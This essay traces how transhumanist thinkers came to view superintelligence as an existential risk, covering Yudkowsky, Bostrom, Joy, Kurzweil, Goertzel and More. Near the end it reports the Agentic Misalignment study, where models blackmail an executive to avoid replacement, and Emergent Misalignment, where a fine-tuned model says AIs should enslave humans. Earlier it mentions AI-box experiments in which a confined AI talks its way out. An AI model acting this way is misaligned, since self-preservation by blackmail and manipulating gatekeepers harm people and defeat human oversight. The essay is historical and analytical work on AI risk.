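Yudkowsky explained his earlier confidence in a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008), posted on the 17th, is the most useful for understanding the wider movement. In it he recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* when he was nine. Pournelle was replying to predictions of famine and exhausted resources, and to people who wanted to regulate nuclear power "into oblivion". Yudkowsky came away believing that scientists and engineers had produced prosperity, and with it democracy and the end of slavery, and that their opponents were the sort of people who had once resisted smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry.

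A child with this picture could still have noticed that a technology was dangerous, but he most despised people who took a middle position. When someone said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he presumed that the speaker either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate the technology out of existence. He could hardly say the same thing himself without feeling that he had joined them. The culture therefore gave him a motive to discount any warning before examining it, and made a partial change of mind feel like defection.

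In 2008 he still thought that regulators had usually been too cautious, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He saw his mistake as thinking that avoiding everything the bad guys did would make him one of the good guys. Some of his readers thought he had conceded too little. One pointed out that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because a regulator exists. Another objected to generalising from medicine to all technology, since an unsafe steam engine in the 1800s could kill perhaps dozens of people. This second criticism applies directly to AI, because a record of groundless fears about technologies that people survived can't show how a technology capable of killing everyone would turn out.

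*Raised in Technophilia* traces Yudkowsky's first doubts to an argument about molecular nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts thought that defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the argument he had noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He already planned to pursue AI, and he now decided to run "full steam ahead on AI" for a new reason, which was to have it before nanotechnology.

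Yudkowsky gave up the belief itself in late 2002, according to his *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had begun to think of a mind as an optimisation process, a mechanism that predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that score highest on some measure. Such a mechanism will steer the future towards whatever the measure rewards, and it will not look for a better measure. When he applied this idea to his 1997 proposals, he saw that, to the extent they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. The LessWrong summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening* also credits the idea of an optimisation process with showing him his mistakes.

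He put most stress on a less technical realisation, that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had admitted for years that the project could fail, but had not taken the danger seriously. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. Now he concluded that being careful, well-meaning and better than every rival project might still not be enough. He had to admit that he was not ready to write code, an admission that he wrote made a person's status among AI builders drop "like a depleted uranium balloon".

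### Checking the recollection against the record

This account is one man's memory, written down six to eleven years after the events in essays meant to teach lessons about reasoning. Some of it fits well with evidence from the time. The nanotechnology argument for haste appears throughout his plan of 1999 and 2000. The Institute launched a programming language for its AI in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In an April 2003 update recorded in Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote that he needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book about rationality, which suggests that he no longer thought the work could start with the people he had.

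According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he did not notice before 1997 that anything more than individual lives was at risk. But list members had raised the danger of extinction with him in 1996, and he had answered that he would not mind it if human lives had no objective meaning. The two accounts are compatible if he was thinking of the survival of intelligence, which the machines would have continued, rather than the survival of humanity. In that case, he had considered human extinction but had not counted it as the loss of the future.

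It is also hard to confirm that the change was sudden. In March and July 2002, before the date he gives, Yudkowsky had already played a confined AI in two experiments, and both times he persuaded a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out. In a post on 9 December 2002, he was still defending the AI route on the grounds that nobody would fund research into enhancing human intelligence and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A reader who quoted this post under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* couldn't tell whether it came before or after the realisation. The first clear public sign that he had revised his estimate of the difficulty came in May 2004, when *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described designing a goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species as the hard part of the problem. His published work thus changed over about three years, though he may well have changed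 his mind in a moment.

### Existential risk joins the transhumanist agenda

Bostrom had less to repudiate, since he had listed ways superintelligence might go wrong as early as 1996. In March 2002 he published *Existential Risks* in the transhumanist *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed eleven possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He placed it behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which humanity might be living, but ahead of engineered disease. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator and kills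 the person who asked.

He also explained that the trial and error by which people learned to handle dangerous animals, cars and even wars cannot work for a disaster that leaves no survivors. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%, a subjective judgement with no calculation behind it. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, whereas Yudkowsky in 2001 had wanted only to speed up the ones he favoured.

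The word "potential" made the paper easier for transhumanists to accept. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster included humanity surviving but never being able to develop into something greater, so a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement could qualify. People could therefore want a posthuman future and also fear extinction, since extinction would make that future impossible. Critics of transhumanism have reason to dislike the definition, because it treats the loss of the movement's goal as a catastrophe comparable to everyone's death. But anyone who objects to being killed can accept the case against badly programmed superintelligence, which doesn't depend on this definition.

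The Transhumanist Declaration shows how far the wider movement followed. The 1998 version, which Bostrom and others drafted for the World Transhumanist Association, balanced two dangers. It said it would be tragic if "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" prevented the benefits of technology, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". It also favoured openness to new technology over attempts to ban it. The version that the Association's successor, Humanity+, adopted in March 2009 dropped both the complaint about technophobia and the clause against bans. It recognised "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies" and listed reducing existential risks among "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding.

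That is a real change, but a confident transhumanist could sign the 2009 text without changing any opinion about superintelligence. Neither version names AI as a danger, and both mention artificial intellects as beings whose well-being matters. The word "misuse" suggests people doing harm with a tool, whereas the basic argument for AI risk is that a system could do harm even though its makers mean well.

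### Did transhumanists originate AI safety?

Some transhumanists go further and claim that their habits of mind produced the field. They argue that only people who were used to thinking about distant futures, did not mind sounding like science fiction and expected technology to transform everything were prepared to take superintelligence seriously.

There is good evidence that transhumanists built the first institutions devoted to AI risk. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg all argued about superintelligence on the Extropians' list before they wrote about it elsewhere. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. The investor Peter Thiel, who had also posted in these circles, matched up to $100,000 of donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06. Their ideas also reached academic computer science. The third edition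 of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, according to Timelines.

The central ideas are older, and most came from outside the movement. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1970 he was proposing an association to study the subject, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that a rule against harming people is useless unless the robot also has almost unlimited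 knowledge of what is good and bad for them. Twenty years later the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to define harm precisely enough for software agents to avoid it.

*Creating Friendly AI* cites none of these works, and as late as 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that there were no major works on the topic to cite. He seems to have worked out much of it himself, which speaks well of his reasoning. But the reasoning did not depend on a transhumanist background, since a cybernetician, a statistician and a philosopher had reached similar points without one.

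Independent sources are harder to find after about 2010. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, starts from practical failures in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Although the paper reads like the work of a separate tradition, Amodei had been on a phone call in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell about the institute's work.

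The transhumanists mainly contributed persistence. The association Good proposed did not exist for thirty years, until some Extropians and their friends founded something like it and paid people to work on the problem full time. Their habits of mind explain why they discussed superintelligence at all, but not why some of them became alarmed, because Yudkowsky had the same habits in 1996, when he was confident, and so did most of the people he was arguing with.

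### From building superintelligence to asking for a ban

By 2011 the Singularity Institute said its purpose was to ensure that the powerful effects of advanced machine intelligence benefit society. The next year, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* summarised the Institute's argument that the things people value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so an AI will be unfriendly and will "essentially wipe out humanity" unless its goals are specified with great care. Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute to donors, partly because he thought developers might build AI as a tool that answers questions and has no goals. In 2013 the Institute, under its new name, shifted most of its effort to mathematical research on Friendly AI.

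In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It said it would put policy and public communication first and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, argued for such a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025.

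Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, rather than writing its goals as the designers of 2001 expected to. No one can tell from the numbers what goals the system has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will end up pursuing goals only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence with such strange goals would use energy and matter in ways that left no room for people. They argue that it would win any conflict, although nobody can predict how, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess program without foreseeing the moves. They also argue that engineers could not learn from the failure, because they would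 have tested their methods only on weak systems, and the first system to really test those methods could kill them.

The title is more sweeping than the claim, which covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The evolutionary analogy is the most contestable step. Unlike evolution, developers can plan ahead, test a system, look inside it and retrain it when it misbehaves. That is reassuring only to the extent that good behaviour in a weak system is evidence about a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very poor evidence, because a system that can't take over has little opportunity to show what it would do if it could. A critic can accept this and still find their near-certainty excessive, since it also requires that no intermediate system will expose the problem while people can still act.

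Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty, put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, and outlaw research into more efficient AI. This is very nearly the relinquishment that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2001. They answer his old objection by arguing that training a leading AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could find and control them. A lone hacker would still be a problem, so they would set the legal limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Yudkowsky once cited nuclear weapons to show that humanity could not give up a dangerous technology, but he and Soares now point out that the nuclear powers understood what a nuclear war would do and managed to avoid one.

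## Why did Kurzweil and Goertzel stay confident?

Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel both heard the case for alarm early. Kurzweil unintentionally provoked the first big public argument about it. Goertzel helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines with abilities as broad as a person's, and was for a time the Singularity Institute's Director of Research. Neither denied that AI could wipe out humanity, but both thought it should be built, for mostly different reasons.

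### Bill Joy's warning and the replies

In the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil joined Bill Joy and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil and Searle had just shared a conference panel, and they went on arguing about whether people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people who depend on machines so completely that switching the machines off would be suicide. The book names Kaczynski only on the next page.

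Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from bombs because their products can copy themselves. They also require no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. Joy considered defensive shields and concluded that they would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He saw only one realistic option, "relinquishment", which meant limiting some kinds of research. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for the new technologies, because companies were developing them for profit. His doubts about intelligent machines came partly from a career spent trying, with limited success, to make software reliable. He also thought that people tend to overestimate their ability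 to design things.

Joy also reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, while Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Kurzweil's estimate allows for a chance of disaster not far below half, so his confidence in 2000 did not come from a belief that the danger was small.

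Max More answered Joy within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accusing him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject and calling relinquishment unrealistic. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that nobody can say even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so nobody can judge in advance which technologies to forgo. But if consequences are that hard to foresee, nobody can know in advance that they will be good either. Dertouzos's point therefore favours going ahead only if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop.

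Kurzweil's own reply, *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), was friendlier. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturisation across all of industry, so there is no single programme to cancel. Abandoning whole fields would, in his view, deny treatment to millions of sick people and be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a ban to leave the work to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

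Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or would design them to need copying instructions from a secure central server. Regulators, technological "immune systems" and computer-assisted surveillance would address the remaining risks.

Kurzweil's confidence rested on his belief in exponential progress, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. By his estimate, the twenty-first century would bring as much change as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents the law as his reason for calling the Singularity inevitable as well as likely. In the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he said that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that campaigning for relinquishment would only distract people from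 building defences. If the law is true, Joy's remedy looks hopeless, but the law has no bearing on whether the Singularity will go well.

Kurzweil based his confidence on the record of defences, with computer viruses as his test case. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but he estimated that antivirus defences had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one percent of the networks' benefit. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone and replied that society would respond far more intensely to something that did.

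The comparison with computer viruses works reasonably well for engineered germs but badly for superintelligence. People who write antivirus software are much cleverer than a virus and can study each new one after it has done some harm, but they might not have these advantages over a superintelligence. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil asked whether robots smarter than people would stay friendly to them, but he offered no specific safeguard against robots that didn't.

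### Would people merge with AI?

Kurzweil's more distinctive answer is that there will be no separate race of machines to fear. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he said people would merge with AI instead of competing with it, and become "a million times smarter" by about 2045. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an essay adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expected brain–computer interfaces to start adding non-biological thinking to human brains in the 2030s. The biological part would stay the same while the non-biological part grew exponentially, so by the late 2030s most of a person's thinking would happen outside the original brain. On this view, people would have no reason to fear a takeover by superintelligence because they would be part of the superintelligence.

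Kurzweil's own dates pose a problem for the idea that merging with machines will protect people. He has long expected human-level AI by 2029, before the interfaces he describes would begin to extend anyone's thinking, so separate machines would arrive first. If they improved slowly, people might still catch up, but a fast takeoff would be over before the merger had properly begun. The merger would therefore protect people only if something else had already kept the early machines safe. Brain implants so far help paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech, but they don't improve anyone's thinking.

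Joining a machine to a brain does not determine the machine's goals. If the added part does nearly all the thinking, its design matters as much as it would in a separate machine. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he asks where human decision-making will be once people's thoughts "largely use nonbiological systems". He sees the question as a reason to stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI, though an alarmed reader would see it as a description of how people might lose control without noticing. Competition is also a problem, because a developer who left out the slow biological part might build a faster system.

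Others object to the merger even if it works. Joy doubted that a person who moved into a machine would still be herself "or even human". When he raised the prospect with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Émile Torres sees that as the problem, and complains in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that people are getting used to a push to digitise everything, including humanity.

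### Where Kurzweil's confidence lies

Kurzweil has consistently acknowledged the danger. In 2014, answering warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, he wrote in TIME that "we do have time to devise ethical standards", because he forecast that human-level AI was still fifteen years away (now about three). He told Fortune in 2017 that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all "potentially existential risks", but that technology has historically helped people more than it has hurt them.

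Kurzweil's 2024 essay goes further in acknowledging the dangers of AI, and some passages, read alone, might make him seem alarmed. He praises the principles that came out of the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, in which he took part. He accepts that people won't be able to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He recommends research into getting AI systems to say what they know instead of what their users want to hear. He also expects military powers to race for superintelligence, and thinks the race could lead them to neglect safety.

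He is nonetheless "cautiously optimistic", partly because he thinks the market gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial. Companies build AI to solve people's problems, and each step towards superintelligence has to win customers. He also thinks AI will reflect human values because it grows out of human civilisation and "in an important sense it will *be* us". Finally, he remembers growing up among people who thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he takes its absence as evidence that humanity can handle terrible technologies.

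The market argument is at odds with the arms race Kurzweil predicts, since an army trying to win a war needs different things from AI than a customer who wants a helpful assistant. Customers can also judge only the behaviour they see. Nor does it make AI safe to say that it will be "us", since nuclear arsenals grew out of human civilisation too. Those arsenals are also a poor precedent for AI, because a missile doesn't form its own plans and because only survivors can look back on a near miss. Kurzweil also wants AI's powers "broadly distributed" so that they reflect everyone's values. That might prevent a tyranny, but it would put dangerous abilities within reach of the small groups that Joy feared.

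So Kurzweil trusts people more than machines. He does not think a superintelligence will be good by nature, but he trusts that companies, governments and researchers, working roughly as they do now, will correct mistakes quickly enough, and that the merger will eventually make the question moot. He remains a standard voice on the subject. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including his.

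### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel knew and liked the people he disagreed with. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI, and by 2010 he was an adviser to the Institute and chairman of Humanity+. That year, after he blogged about his work, commenters inspired by the Institute told him they hoped the work would fail so that he didn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

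Goertzel answered in October 2010 with a post, which IEET also carried, about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that pursuing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might kill everyone but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it himself.

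1. Most possible minds are unfriendly. If you picked a mind at random from all the minds that could exist, it would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this "reasonably plausible". His reservation was that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, the hope on which the young Yudkowsky had relied, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

2. Human values are fragile. A machine with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them at all. Goertzel doubted it, because human values have already changed a great deal and exist in many forms. He expected them to go on changing along with AGI.

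3. Takeoff will be fast. Once AGI reaches a certain level it will improve itself so quickly that nobody can intervene. Goertzel thought this possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

4. Only a proof of safety will do. A fast takeoff that begins from any other design will probably end badly for people. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds, and thought that researchers would learn them by experimenting with early AGI.

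He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because a theorem about an ideal computer applies to a physical machine only if our physics is right, and because "friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any practical AGI would be somewhat unpredictable.

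Goertzel's alternative was to build modest AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a sudden takeoff.

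Critics attacked the plan's first step. Programmers know that untested parts of software usually have bugs, and here the untested part would be the one that stops the machine from killing people. A machine clever enough to fix its own bugs might not help, because it might disagree with its makers about what counts as a bug. The critics also thought Goertzel had misread the point about fragile values. They mainly feared that programmers would fail to put human values into the machine in the first place, before any drift could occur, which is a stronger argument than the one he had answered.

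### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated the matter with Goertzel in writing between January and May 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a long list of their points of agreement. Both thought that AGI was likely in the 21st century, that it would transform the world, that it might destroy humanity and that it would take careful effort to get right. Both also wanted to defeat involuntary death and enhance people by merging them with technology.

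Goertzel complained that the Institute's supporters kept basing their arguments on random minds. When Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers in 2010, she argued, by his account, that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a random mind was very unlikely to be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it with care. She then retreated, he said, to the position that the risk was not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

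Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said the view was common there but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction.

A commenter on LessWrong thought the argument was easy enough to state, and added a step to Goertzel's reconstruction in which the AI, during a fast takeoff, would come to understand itself well enough to make its goals permanent, including any mistakes in them. Another commenter replied that the argument was less secure than it looked, because nobody had built an AGI and many people expect intelligent beings to respond to moral truths. They also observed that Goertzel tended to picture an AI as something like a person, while people on LessWrong pictured a program.

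Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed most about the link between intelligence and goals. Goertzel gave the example of a superintelligence that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this goal "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser thought it was stupid only by human standards, which the machine would have no reason to share. Like Bostrom in 1997, he expected such a machine to keep its goal.

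Goertzel refined his position in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replied, "Who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the real world a mind's intelligence and its goals strongly affect each other. He thought a machine built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. A LessWrong reader pointed out that plenty of intelligent humans have spent their lives on pi.

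The Interdependency Thesis is the better way to put the question, because people will build particular machines by particular methods, and what matters is which goals those methods produce. But intelligence and goals could be closely linked in practice without the link favouring people, and Goertzel gave no reason to think it would.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether almost any capable machine would try to protect itself and gather resources. Goertzel thought this followed only if AIs evolved by competing with one another, while Muehlhauser thought it followed from planning alone. Muehlhauser had the better argument, because the basic argument for AI risk gives a reason for a machine to seek power even if it has no rivals. But that argument is about machines that choose plans by how well they serve a goal, and Goertzel doubted that superintelligences would work that way.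 He compared calling a superhuman mind an "optimisation power" to a dog calling a person an "eating and mating power".

### Facts, burdens of proof and the value of staying human

Most of this disagreement was about factual questions, such as how quickly an AGI can improve itself, whether a small error in its values grows, whether self-protection requires competition, and whether anyone can prove a practical system safe. Evidence could in principle answer these questions, but in 2012 there was very little. Goertzel acknowledged that his own case rested on intuition. He felt strongly that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could defend only the weaker claim that it "might".

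Better evidence would not have settled who had the burden of proof. Goertzel remarked that in a democratic society a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was probably right about how societies behave, but people accept that arrangement because most failed projects hurt mainly those who chose to take part. Someone who wants to sell a new drug or run a reactor has to show that it is safe first. If Goertzel was right to concede that AGI could kill everyone, the same rule should apply to his project, and Salamon's "better safe than sorry" is a more serious argument than he allowed. Goertzel answered that delaying AGI would also kill people. Avoiding it out of speculative fear, he wrote, means "you're killing my grandma", because AGI could cure her.

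The remaining disagreement was about how much humanity's survival in its present form matters. Goertzel did not want the human race wiped out. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing", wanted others to have the same chance and thought that people who preferred to stay human should be able to. Muehlhauser could have agreed with all of that. They differed over change that nobody exactly chooses. When Goertzel called human values robust, he counted whatever they became with AGI's help as still human values. Someone who wants the future to keep what people care about now would call the same process a loss. So the dispute over whether human values are fragile, which seemed factual, was partly about what deserves to last. Kurzweil and Joy disagreed in much the same way, since Kurzweil counts the merged beings of the 2040s as people and Joy feared they would have lost their humanity.

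### Goertzel's later views

In 2010 Goertzel listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he responded to Bostrom's book in his own paper, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015). He granted that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments had some logical foundation, but objected that both men showed a terrible outcome was possible and then talked as if it were likely. He also thought they had mistaken a problem with reward-maximising AI for a problem with all AI. He preferred to think of intelligence as open-ended, continually remaking its own goals in contact with the world.

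In October 2025, Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He still maintained that a mind's values depend on how people build and teach it, and that AGI would be safest if many groups developed it openly, with no single company or government in control. He also promotes this approach through the Beneficial AGI conferences.

### What present-day AI can settle

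Goertzel was right that nobody is building a random mind. Companies train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and the result understands human values well and usually behaves politely. But people who are alarmed about AI no longer base their argument on random minds. When Soares repeated his warning on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he tied it to "modern methods" of building AI, so Goertzel's point doesn't answer it.

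The evidence on whether values are fragile is mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. Narrow training had damaged the model's behaviour well beyond programming, roughly as people who call values fragile would predict. But OpenAI researchers found the same year that training on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. That favours Goertzel's belief in learning by experiment, at least while the system can't resist correction.

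In a separate experiment relevant to self-protection, described in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen AI models in fictional companies and gave them access to company email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers tried to blackmail him, some in most runs. These systems had not evolved by competing with other AIs, so Goertzel's condition seems unnecessary. The scenario was contrived, though, and left the models few other ways to protect their goals. They may also have been imitating the many stories about desperate people and rebellious machines in their training data. Imitation would not make them safe, but it would be a different cause from the planning Muehlhauser had in mind.

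The gradual progress of recent years fits Goertzel's forecast better than a scenario in which a basement program takes over the world in a month. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which he expected, if at all, only after AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person. Developers build and test systems without waiting for proofs of safety, much as he recommended, but they have skipped the step in which humanity stops to decide together what to do with the results. OpenCog has not produced a human-level mind, so nobody has been able to test his strongest intuition, that such a mind would turn out kind if people raised it well.

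The physicist Michael Nielsen has come to share Goertzel's fear of "nasty humans." In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, but he has since become worried about superintelligence for another reason. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer, and how easily people will be able to create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. Joy made nearly the same case in 2000. Making an AI well behaved does not remove this danger, because the AI could cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked.

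## Is delaying superintelligence more dangerous than building it?

Goertzel's claim that delaying AGI would kill his grandmother is a short version of what is now the main argument of confident transhumanists. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, and a superintelligence might learn to prevent it, so each year without one means deaths it could have prevented. People who use this argument don't have to think that superintelligence is safe, only that waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Max More has argued along these lines for more than twenty years, starting with a general rule about new technology.

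### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle after the Extropy Institute's 2004 online summit. Natasha Vita-More chaired it, and the keynote participants included Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The participants were looking for an alternative to the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. In its strongest versions, that principle requires innovators to prove a product harmless before selling it. More objected in *The Proactionary Principle* that people who apply this rule imagine the worst a technology might do and assume that going without it harms nobody.

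The main idea of More's alternative is that anyone weighing a restriction should count the benefits it would prevent as fully as the harms. Econlib (2007) identified this as the economic idea of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. More also wanted technological risks treated on the same basis as natural ones. By this reasoning, a death from old age during a pause on superintelligence matters as much as a death caused by a machine, which is hard to dispute.

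The principle's more detailed rules conflict when the danger is extinction. *The Proactionary Principle* (July 2005 version) ranks known threats to health above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones. Both rules favour fighting ageing, which is certain and already under way. But it also ranks irreversible effects above temporary ones, and it lets people discount a harm only as far as they could adapt to it, which rules out discounting extinction. The principle permits restrictions on an activity whose possible effects are both severe and reasonably probable, so someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% could support restricting it and still claim to follow More's rules.

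More also places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which goes beyond weighing the harms of delay and development equally. Since neither side can prove its case about superintelligence, this burden of proof makes uncertainty a reason to proceed.

### More's case against a pause, and Wood's reply

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, summarised an article in which Max More called this "a terrible idea". He thought a moratorium would hold back medicine and life extension, and that China and Russia would probably ignore it. He also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during the pause and AI advances suddenly once the pause ends.

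He had two reasons for thinking that superintelligence would probably leave people alone. One was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This explains why a machine that respects people's property might trade with them, but it doesn't protect people from a machine that can take what it wants more easily than buy it. His other reason, close to one Hanson gave in 1996, was that competition among many AIs would probably keep any single one from ruling.

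More accepted some limits on AI. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, and he preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. This preference weakens his argument from ageing, because the more special-purpose AI can do for medicine, the fewer lives would be lost to a pause in general AI.

Later that year More published "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", which discussed the possible gains from AI alongside the dangers. David Wood (2023) gave a friendly but critical response in *The rise of AI*. He thought More had left readers with only two choices, to stop in fear or to hurry towards the benefits. He compared the situation to reaching a dangerous river with a fertile valley on the far side. Travellers can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a better crossing or build a bridge.

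Wood's second objection was to the way More estimated the risk. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive, able to improve itself and the only one of its kind. If a catastrophe requires all eight, and they are independent, its probability is the product of theirs. Eight conditions with a 50% chance each give a risk of 0.4%, but at 90% each they give 43%, so the result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. The conditions are also not independent, because a machine that can improve itself is more likely to escape control.

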